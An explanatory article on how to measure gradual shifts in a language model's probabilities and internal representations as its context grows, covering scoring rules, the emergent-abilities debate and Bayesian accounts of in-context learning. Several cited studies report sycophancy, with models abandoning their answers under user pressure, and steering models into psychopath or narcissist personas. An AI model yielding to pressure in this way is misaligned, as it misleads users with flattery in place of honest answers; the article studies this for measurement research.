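# Measuring Gradual Change Across a Language Model's Context Before Its Answers Change

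## What can change inside a language model before its answers change?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. The text it takes in, called its context, can include instructions, examples and the earlier turns of a conversation. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after training, but the model's answers can still change considerably during a conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge model labelled the position a chatbot took on each of five turns of a conversation, and the label stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of conversations.

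A record of that kind holds one label per turn. It shows the turn on which the model's position changed, but it doesn't show how close the model was to changing one turn earlier. Measuring that requires quantities that vary continuously, and a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes many of them while producing each answer.

### From a prompt to an answer

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "Is a tomato a fruit? Answer yes or no.", software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a representation. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces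 3,200 representations. Google's Gemma 2-2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each vector.

Every layer adds something to the vectors it receives, in two steps. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. Attention computes a weighted sum over vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The sum includes only the current and earlier positions, so later text does not affect it.

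Because of that restriction, only the last position has access to the entire context, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model predicts the next token from that position. The representation of the tenth token is the same whether ten more tokens follow it or two thousand. To learn how a conversation has altered a model's handling of the tomato question, a researcher therefore has to ask the question after the conversation, and again after a longer stretch of it.

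At the top of the stack, the model rescales the last position's vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then, in the notation of *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) slightly simplified,

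p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Finally the software picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, which gives the greedy answer. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again for the next.

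### Learning with fixed weights

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with no worked examples in the context, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Each example is called a shot. Performance improved with more shots, without any updates to the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they now use the term for much more than worked examples. Here it means any change in a model's predictions that comes from material in its context while the weights stay fixed, which includes the effect of a user's arguments as well as that of a list of solved problems. Context length is the amount of such material before the point of measurement, counted in tokens, shots or conversation turns.

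There is no paradox in fixed weights giving changing predictions. The output is a function of the weights and the context, so a different context can give a different output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made the link to ordinary learning exact. Write A(x) for the output of attention on a token x alone, A(C, x) for its output when context C comes first, and δ for the difference. The next step multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. Now drop the context and add to W the matrix

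ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Then (W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + Wδ = W A(C, x), which is exactly what the context would have produced. The model never carries out this update, and each token x would need a different one. The identity holds for any context, including useless ones, so it explains how in-context learning is possible but can't be used to predict when a particular answer will change.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models short patterns of arbitrary words that followed one of two rules: the last word repeats either the first or the second. The model then had to complete a new pattern. Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

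### Answers, probabilities and representations

At each context length, a researcher can record the model's answer, the probabilities that produced it, or the representations that produced the probabilities. Suppose a user insists throughout a conversation that a tomato is a vegetable, and after every second turn the researcher asks the model whether it is one. The numbers below are invented, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

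| Turns of argument so far | Logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" | Probability of "yes" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | yes |
| 8 | −0.4 | 0.40 | no |

Someone who logs only the last column sees four identical answers and then a reversal. The probability has been falling the whole time.

Representations can change even more without affecting the answer. The difference between the two logits is the dot product of the rescaled final vector and the difference between the matrix rows for "yes" and "no". Only movement along that one direction affects the choice between them. In Llama 3.1-8B, the vector can change in 4,095 other directions without altering the odds between "yes" and "no". For instance, the conversation might shift the representation from botany towards cooking well before the shift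 affects the two logits, or without ever affecting them.

Real models can give identical answers while differing greatly in how easily those answers change. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested commercial models on moral questions, asking each question 21 times to estimate the model's probabilities, and then challenged the answers. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, the effect on the model's answer was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the 21 draws had clearly split than on questions where they had all agreed. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten near-boundary questions, against 25.5 over the whole set of 240. The study compared different questions at one moment and did not follow one question as its context grew. Repeated sampling also measures small changes poorly when a model is nearly certain. Even 21 identical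 answers are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer, and early drift would begin in that range.

In Wessel's pattern task, a set of attention heads (units within the attention step) that handle the rule was already detectable after one example, when accuracy was 17%. Copying those heads' activations from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy on one rule from 17% to 88%, so the mechanism already worked with one example but seems to have lacked a strong enough input. However, accuracy counts only final answers, and the probability of the right word may already have been rising. If so, the internal measurement was early only compared with accuracy, which is a crude measure.

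Internal change can also be unrelated to task performance. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examined whether the path of a model's representations through a text becomes straighter as the model learns from context. In some settings, the straightening did not correlate with the model's ability to solve the task.

### Depth, position and context length

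"Earlier" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Depth is the number of layers a representation has passed through, with the text held fixed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) measured a provisional probability of "yes" at each layer as models answered yes-or-no questions about images. This probability fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before it settled. These changes all occur during the computation of a single token, so they show at which layers an answer forms, but not whether a longer conversation would change it.

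Token position is a token's place within one text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) followed models as they reasoned towards agreeing with a user's suggestion. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' representations. The probes detected the coming agreement with 55–68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, where chance is 50%, and 73–78% at the sentence where the model committed to agreeing. Each new token of reasoning lengthens the context, so position and context length increase together here. But the probed token also changes at every step, so a difference between two readings may come from the token itself rather than from the text before it.

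To isolate the effect of context length, researchers can ask a model the same question after different amounts of text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this with Google's Gemma 3. They replayed conversations to the model and asked the same yes-or-no questions after successive turns, starting from an empty prompt (turn 0). At every layer, they took the representation at the answer token, "Yes" or "No". In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, factual and non-factual answers to questions on that topic switched sides along the direction that had separated them, while answers to general science questions stayed separated roughly as before. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where factuality first became reliably readable, and persisted through the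 later layers. Because layer and token position are held fixed in each comparison, the shift can only come from the conversation.

### Leads, and the meaning of "gradual"

A lead is the number of tokens, shots or turns by which one measurement changes before another. Calculating it requires a rule for what counts as a change. In the tomato table, if the probability counts as changed once it falls below 0.8, it changes at turn 4 and the answer changes at turn 8, so the lead is four turns. With a threshold of 0.6, the lead is two turns. The researcher measured only every second turn, so each of these turn numbers could be off by one.

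*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive steps of their reasoning and found that, on multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer flipped and soon flipped back about three times per reasoning trace. A rule based on the first crossing will count many of these brief flips as changes, so a usable rule also needs a minimum duration.

Part of the lead in the table follows from arithmetic. A probability that falls smoothly from 0.95 to 0.40 must pass 0.8 before 0.5, so probabilities will nearly always seem to change before the greedy answer does. Representations need not change before probabilities, and experiments differ on which comes first. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, found that a model's representations settled into the structure of a task shortly before its accuracy began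 to climb fast. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, found that representations changed later. They had pairs of models argue from opposite sides for ten rounds and trained a classifier to detect agreement from the representations. After a model switched to its partner's view, its representations remained distinguishable from those of pairs that had agreed all along, and the gap narrowed over the next three turns. Some of that gap may simply reflect the earlier argument, which the other pairs never had.

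Context grows in whole tokens, so strictly every curve over context length is a staircase, and often the natural step is larger than one token. Each shot in Wessel's task takes six tokens, and the climb from 17% to 93% happens between prompts of 11 and 29 tokens, a span of three shots. A change can reasonably be called gradual if it spreads over many of the smallest steps available, and abrupt if most of it falls within one such step even after the researcher has measured every length around it. Steepness alone does not make a change abrupt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe behaviour that changes slowly at first, then rapidly around a probability of one half, then levels off. That curve would look like a jump if it were measured at only a few widely spaced lengths.

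Averaging can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a sudden switch in each conversation look like gradual change. In the experiment by Simhi and colleagues, a pair of models either agreed or didn't at any given turn. Yet the share of pairs in agreement rose smoothly, roughly as it would if a disagreeing pair had the same fixed chance of reaching agreement on every turn.

To be a useful warning, a measurement should shift before the model's answer changes, but not in conversations where the answer never changes. If it comes from inside the model, it should also provide warning that the output probabilities don't, since those are far easier to obtain from an open model.

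## Which scores of a model's output reveal gradual change?

A score is the formula that turns a model's answers or probabilities into the number on the chart, and the choice of score considerably affects when the output appears to change. The same outputs can give a flat line with a jump at the end under one score and a steady climb under another.

### Right-or-wrong scores

The coarsest score is 1 if the greedy answer matches a target answer chosen in advance, and 0 if it doesn't. With two possible answers, the score changes when the target's probability passes 0.5. A rise from 0.01 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0, and a further rise to 0.51 changes it to 1. With more than two answers, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. A target with probability 0.35 is the greedy answer if the other two answers have 0.33 and 0.32, but not if one of them has 0.60, so the score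 can change while the target's probability stays the same.

Accuracy averages this score over many questions, so it looks smoother if the answers flip at different context lengths. If the questions are all about equally hard, the answers flip together and accuracy jumps too.

Exact match introduces a further distortion when answers have several tokens, because it gives credit only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.80. The chance of a perfect answer is 0.80²⁰, or about 0.01. That chance rises to 0.36 at 0.95 per token and 0.82 at 0.99, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 4 to 1 to 0.2. Exact match therefore stays near zero until the model is already getting about four in five tokens right.

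In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) base an argument about larger and smaller models, described below, on this multiplication. They treat the tokens as independent, which they concede is false for real models. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because the probability that a model samples a given string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The assumption only lets one number stand for all 20 token probabilities.

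Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculated how much exact-match scoring delays an apparent breakthrough. If the error on each of k fields shrinks as a/λ^α as the scale λ grows, then requiring all k fields to be correct raises the scale at which the score crosses a given threshold by a factor of about k^(1/α). With α = 1 and 20 fields, the score crosses the threshold at a scale 20 times larger. They also tested a panel of contemporary language models on multi-field problems. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly across the panel. In their work λ is the scale of the model, but the same algebra applies to the number of shots, provided that errors shrink in the same way as shots are added.

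### Log-probability, log-odds and the Brier score

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the target answer after a context C. Three continuous scores are in common use.

The log-probability is log p, with the natural logarithm. Its unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability at position t is

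log p(yₜ | C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

To get the log-probability of a target answer, the researcher appends the answer to the context and reads off the model's probability for each of the answer's tokens, even if the model would have written something else. The negative of this log-probability is the loss, which training reduces.

The log-odds compare the target with its alternatives:

log-odds = log(p / q)

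where q is the total probability of the alternatives. If those include every other possible answer, q = 1 − p. For two single-token answers such as "yes" and "no", the log-odds equal the difference between their logits.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target outcome:

Brier = Σᵢ (oᵢ − pᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other answer. Lower is better. With two answers the sum comes to 2(1 − p)², and many researchers drop the factor of 2, as the table below does.

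The table shows a hypothetical model's results on a hypothetical task with two possible answers. The log-odds of the target after N shots are −6 + √N. The square root is convenient, but it is also defensible because Bigelow and colleagues derive log-odds that grow as N to the power 1 − α, which is a square root when α = ½.

| Shots (N) | Log-odds | Probability of target | Log-probability | Brier score (1 − p)² | Greedy answer |
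|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 0.987 | other |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.964 | other |
| 16 | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | 0.776 | other |
| 25 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 | 0.534 | other |
| 36 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 | 0.250 | tie |
| 49 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.31 | 0.072 | target |
| 64 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 | 0.014 | target |

As in the tomato conversation, the greedy answer doesn't show a steady change, but here the continuous scores also differ in how large the change appears. Between 1 and 4 shots, the log-probability rises by about one nat because the probability nearly triples. The Brier score falls by only 0.02, which few people would notice on a chart from 0 to 1.

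The difference comes from how each score responds to a small rise in the log-odds. The log-probability rises by 1 − p times that amount, and the Brier score falls by 2p(1 − p)² times it. At one shot these factors are 0.99 and 0.013. The Brier factor reaches its maximum of about 0.30 at p = 1/3, shortly before the greedy answer flips. A Brier chart therefore makes this model seem to learn mostly between 16 and 49 shots, where 72% of the score's total fall occurs but only 43% of the total rise in log-odds.

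Log-probability can also understate change, because it moves little when an answer is already likely. Between 49 and 64 shots, the log-odds rise by one unit and the log-probability by only 0.19. This matters whenever a context gradually weakens an answer the model starts out sure of. In the invented tomato conversation, the first two turns of argument lower the log-probability of "yes" by 0.08 nats and raise that of "no" by 0.92. Both numbers reflect the same shift, but a researcher tracking only "yes" could easily dismiss it as noise. The answer that is becoming more likely is the better one to track. Log-odds avoid the choice, since swapping the two answers only reverses the sign.

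A score that is highly sensitive to small probabilities can register changes that have little practical effect. A rise in probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million adds 4.6 nats to the log-odds, but users would almost never see the effect. Small changes can also be rounding error. If the software stores logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125, so a drift of 0.1 in the log-odds may come only from rounding.

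### What proper scoring does and doesn't guarantee

The Brier score is popular despite being so insensitive early on, in large part because it is proper. A rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the announced probability equals the believed one. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.6 chance. Under squared error, announcing 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24 and announcing 0.65 gives 0.2425, so the forecaster does best by being honest. Under absolute error, the same exaggeration lowers the average penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. The negative log-probability of the outcome is also proper, but unlike the Brier score it has no upper limit, so a single outcome to which the forecaster gave probability zero makes the total penalty infinite.

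Whether a score is proper matters when the context is uncertain. Suppose the labels of the worked examples follow a rule 80% of the time and are wrong otherwise. A model that has learned this perfectly should settle at a probability of 0.8 for the rule's answer. Both proper scores are best at that value when the researcher scores the model against fresh labels drawn in the same way, whereas the absolute error would be best at a probability of 1. A target log-probability that levels off at −0.22 (the logarithm of 0.8) has therefore finished rising, though it might look stuck.

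However, properness determines only where the best score lies, not the shape of the curve leading to it. In the table, the two proper scores look quite different in the early rows even though they describe the same seven distributions. When the target is the answer a persuasive user is pushing for, there may be no uncertain outcome to forecast, and sensitivity is the more useful criterion.

### Choosing the target and its alternatives

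The target need not be the correct answer. In a study of flattery, it would be the user's opinion, and in a study of persuasion, it would be the argument's conclusion. But the researcher has to choose it before looking at the results. If the scores of several answers drift at random and the researcher picks whichever answer the model ends up giving, that answer's score will usually have risen beforehand, and the rise will look like a warning.

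The choice of alternatives matters just as much, because language models spread probability over their whole vocabulary. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that listing the choices in the prompt, or adding even one worked example, moves probability onto the listed answers but doesn't always help the model choose between them.

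An answer's log-probability can be misleading at the start of a sweep over context length. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.02 each before any examples, and the other 0.96 goes to openings such as "Well" or "That". After one example, it gives them 0.45 each. The log-probability of "yes" has risen by 3.1 nats, a larger change than any in the table between 1 and 16 shots. But the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are still zero, because the model has learned the format of the answer and nothing about the question. A careful report would therefore give both the log-odds between the listed answers and their combined probability.

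Renormalising can make a score track training compute less closely, though. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each score correlated with training compute on each question. In their illustrative example, the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct choice over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the probabilities to the listed choices cut that share to about 40%. Moving from there to the Brier score changed the share little, and then moving to accuracy lowered it again.

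They trace the loss to the wrong answers. The score now depends on how probability moves among a few specific wrong answers, and those movements are much less regular than the growth in the correct answer's probability. The raw log-probability is smoother because it leaves out part of what decides the answer, so its smoothness doesn't make it the better measure here. If the probabilities of the wrong answers are changing, a researcher who wants to predict a flip has to track them, and their separate curves may show which one is about to lose.

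### Several wordings, several tokens

One answer can also have many wordings, which compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model would more naturally generate "bathtub", and any probability it assigns to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". In the paper's other example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

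A growing context can shift probability between wordings without touching the opinion behind them. If the first examples write "Yes" and later ones write "yes", the curve for "Yes" may fall while the model's verdict stays where it was. The simplest remedy is to list the acceptable wordings in advance and add up their probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide by how likely the wording is anyway:

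score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

where the neutral prompt is a short phrase that calls for the same type of answer, such as "because" for a question about causes. In a context sweep, the neutral prompt should presumably come after the same conversation as the question does. Otherwise a conversation that makes the word "no" more likely everywhere will pass for a change of mind about tomatoes.

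When an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Longer answers tend to score lower because they add more terms, so a common correction divides the sum by the number of tokens. This correction helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a task of choosing how a passage continues. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easier ARC science questions. Dividing by the neutral-prompt probability did best on CommonsenseQA (66.7%, against 61.0% for the plain probability) and worst of the three on HellaSwag.

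For one fixed target, dividing by length only rescales the curve, but it can make a change look smaller than it is. If the target is "The answer is no" and only the last word is in doubt, a rise of 1.9 nats on "no" averages out to less than 0.5 nats per token. Plotting each position separately avoids this problem. Another option is to score an answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) do in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. This score is continuous but closely related to exact match, because if the largest loss is below 0.69 nats, every target token has a probability above one half and greedy decoding is certain to reproduce the whole answer.

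### Loss at two positions

All these scores need a target. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning without one. Their in-context learning score is the difference between a model's average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, taken over many ordinary texts. A model that uses context well should predict the 500th token better than the 50th.

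They applied it to 34 transformers during training. Early in training, the improvement from token 50 to token 500 was less than 0.15 nats. Within a narrow window of training, it grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, which means the typical probability of the actual next token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. This jump occurs over training time. Within any one trained model, the score measures how much context helps but not when the improvement occurs.

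Comparing only two positions can't distinguish gradual change from a sudden one. In the worked example, the log-probability rises by 4.9 nats between 1 and 64 shots. The figure would be the same if the log-probability stayed flat for 40 shots and then rose by the full amount on the next. The score also misses any change before the first position. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same score for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the first position used in the score. For a fuller picture, they plotted the slope of the loss against the logarithm of the token position. Before the jump in training, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50. Afterwards, it kept improving beyond that point.

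Another weakness is that their measure averages over all tokens, and they acknowledge that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits a smooth training loss into the losses of groups of similar examples and finds sudden improvements in individual groups that the total did not show. The same could easily happen along a context. Most tokens in a conversation have nothing to do with whether tomatoes are fruit, so a complete reversal on that question would barely change the average loss.

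### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the advice to use continuous scores comes from a separate argument about whether models acquire abilities suddenly as they get bigger. Researchers had reported tasks on which small models scored near zero and large ones did well, with little in between, and called these abilities emergent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also enlarged the test set, since a test of 100 questions can't register an accuracy of 0.1%, and found that even the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection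 of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

This case has two weaknesses. BIG-Bench tasks have different preferred scores, so the 92% partly reflects which scores people happened to use. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the formula that decided what counted as a jump. The formula divides the overall range of scores by the median step between models, so four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

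*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) posed the more serious challenge. The researchers trained more than 30 models and plotted performance against average loss on training text rather than model size. On MMLU, a four-option exam, models of every size stayed at chance until that loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score.

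The Brier score did fall before the turning point, but Du and colleagues showed that this need not mean any progress on the task. A model that always answers A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5 on four-option questions, when the squared errors are summed over all the options. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, even though it also ignores the question. Du and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for the smooth LaMDA curves, where by their estimate only the largest model beat uniform guessing. They also criticise tracking the correct option's loss alone, because the loss on wrong options can fall at the same time, leaving the model no better at telling the options apart. Log-odds between the options avoid this problem.

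Zhao and colleagues trained the same model many times from different random starting points. In one experiment, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, in 80 different ways, then trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The copies fell into two clusters, one near 0% accuracy and one at 25% or above. They still formed two clusters when the researchers scored them by loss, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). With 5% MMLU questions, loss separated clusters that accuracy had merged. In a different task, adding long numbers, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but individual runs at neighbouring sizes could differ greatly.

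Scoring explains many jumps, but some remain after the scoring is corrected. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right that a jump in exact match is poor evidence of a jump in the model. The stronger claim that grew out of their paper, that continuous scores make emergence disappear, hasn't held up.

### From model size to context length

None of these experiments varied context length, so their results may not carry over to it. But the arithmetic is the same whatever is on the horizontal axis: a threshold hides a gradual rise, and multiplication delays it. Separate experiments on contexts are needed to find out whether real jumps remain under a continuous score.

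Du and colleagues' point about the Brier score applies almost unchanged to examples in the context. With no examples, a model might answer A to every question, and a few examples might teach it that all four letters occur. Its average Brier score could halve before it had learned anything about the subject. The score of a model that ignores the question therefore belongs on the chart as a baseline.

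When the weights are fixed, the counterpart to random restarts is drawing different examples or reordering the same ones. Suppose the probability of the target at 36 shots, averaged over these contexts, is 0.5. Every context might give 0.5, or half might give 0.98 and the other half 0.02. The mean log-odds are zero in both cases, but the mean log-probability is −0.69 in the uniform case and −1.97 in the split one, and the mean Brier score is 0.25 in the uniform case and 0.48 in the split one. Comparing averages of different scores can therefore reveal a split population, though a histogram of the log-odds at each length shows it more directly.

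The horizontal axis can also make change look sudden. In the worked example, going from 1 to 4 shots adds one unit of log-odds and going from 16 to 64 adds four, although both are fourfold increases. The curve therefore bends upward on a logarithmic axis, which many papers use. Bigelow and colleagues note that a plot against the logarithm of the number of examples should look like sudden learning. The table also has gaps of up to 15 shots, so it can't rule out an abrupt change within one of them.

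*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends several checks before claiming that an ability is emergent: use a continuous score instead of exact match, compare questions of similar difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for internal measures that change first. Most of these checks also apply to measuring change across a context. Removing the examples does not, because their number is the variable under study. The nearest equivalent would be to replace them with unrelated text of the same length, to test whether their content matters or only their length.

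### When the probabilities are hidden

The scores described so far require access to the model's probabilities. Some commercial model providers return log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, and others return none.

A short list of top tokens leaves out the low probabilities where early change would show. Suppose a provider lists five tokens and the fifth has a probability of 0.02. In the worked example, the target would be missing at 1 and 4 shots, and the researcher would know only that its probability was below 0.02. If a chart recorded those missing values as zero, it would show a sudden onset when the target first appeared on the list at a higher shot count. Plotting them as upper limits avoids this error.

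Without log-probabilities, the researcher has to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, which takes many draws when p is small. Separating the table's probabilities at 1 shot and 4 shots by two standard errors takes about 760 draws at each length, whereas one reading of the log-probabilities would show a difference of one nat.

When only the sampled text is available, long answers lose less information about gradual change than one-word answers, because only long answers can get partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's edit distance is one way to measure that credit, and the share of correct fields in a structured answer is another.

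When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the answer that matches its conclusion is usually close to 1, so the log-probability of the answer token mostly repeats what the reasoning has just stated. The share of reasoning traces that end in the target answer might change gradually with context, but estimating it requires sampling whole traces, even on an open model. The researcher can instead skip the reasoning, force an immediate answer and measure its log-probability in one pass, but that answer may not be the one the model would have reached by reasoning.

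## Why might behaviour flip suddenly when evidence builds up steadily?

The log-odds in the worked example, −6 + √N, are based on a theory that a language model uses the examples in its context as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. In this theory, the model's probabilities change roughly as Bayes' rule requires, so evidence can build up with every example while the greedy answer stays the same for a long time, then changes at a single point.

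### From prior odds to a probability

Suppose a conversation consists of personality questions, each followed by the answer a narcissist would give. Call c the hypothesis that the assistant in this text is a narcissist, and c′ the hypothesis that it isn't. The prior odds are p(c)/p(c′), the ratio of their probabilities before any examples. Each example multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that example under c divided by its probability under c′. If the examples x₁ to x_N are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

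log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | c) / p(xᵢ | c′)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds. If a narcissist would give each recorded answer with probability 0.95 and an ordinary assistant with probability 0.35, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so each example adds about one nat. Starting from −6, the log-odds reach 0 after six examples and +6 after twelve.

The sigmoid function, σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), converts log-odds η into a probability. The first three examples raise the probability of c from 0.0025 to 0.047, the next six raise it to 0.953, and the last three raise it to 0.998. Every example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the slope of the sigmoid at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0025 at the start and 0.25 at the midpoint. The first example therefore raises the probability by only 0.004, while the sixth, which brings the log-odds to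 zero, raises it by 0.23.

### Why later examples count for less

With a constant likelihood ratio, the log-odds grow in proportion to N. Earlier work on long contexts had found slower growth: the loss on the next example falls as a power law, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Bigelow and colleagues build this into their version of the theory. They assume that the loss on the nth example exceeds its final value by A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Over N examples the excess adds up to roughly

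Σₙ A/n^α ≈ A N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Multiplying that evidence by a discount proportional to N^(−α) gives log-odds of b + γN^(1−α), where b is the prior log-odds and γ is the strength of the evidence. With γ = 1 and α = ½, as in the worked example, the first example adds 1 nat and the 36th adds 0.08. Redundancy is one plausible reason for the discount, since the 36th narcissistic answer adds little information beyond the first 35.

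The derivation is loose. It comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where N counts training steps and the competing hypotheses are two strategies a small transformer could learn, memorising its training tasks or finding the general rule. Applying the formula to context is a further assumption. The derivation's starting point and result also disagree for large N. In the worked example, the loss on the target falls from 0.127 nats at 64 shots to 0.00005 at 256, whereas a power law with α = ½ that falls towards zero would only halve it. It is probably safest to treat α as a description of the curve's shape.

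### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They used 1,000 questions for each of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so that a general drift towards "yes" wouldn't be mistaken for adopting the persona. They put between 0 and 128 questions already answered in character in the context, then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new one.

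They also varied a second quantity, activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's representations while it computes. To find the vector, they averaged the representations of answers that fitted the persona and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then added m times this vector at one layer, the twelfth in Llama. Their full model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

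where a is the effect of one unit of steering. (Two of the paper's equations give the log-odds opposite signs. Here positive log-odds always favour the target.) Steering thus acts like a change in the prior, and examples act as evidence.

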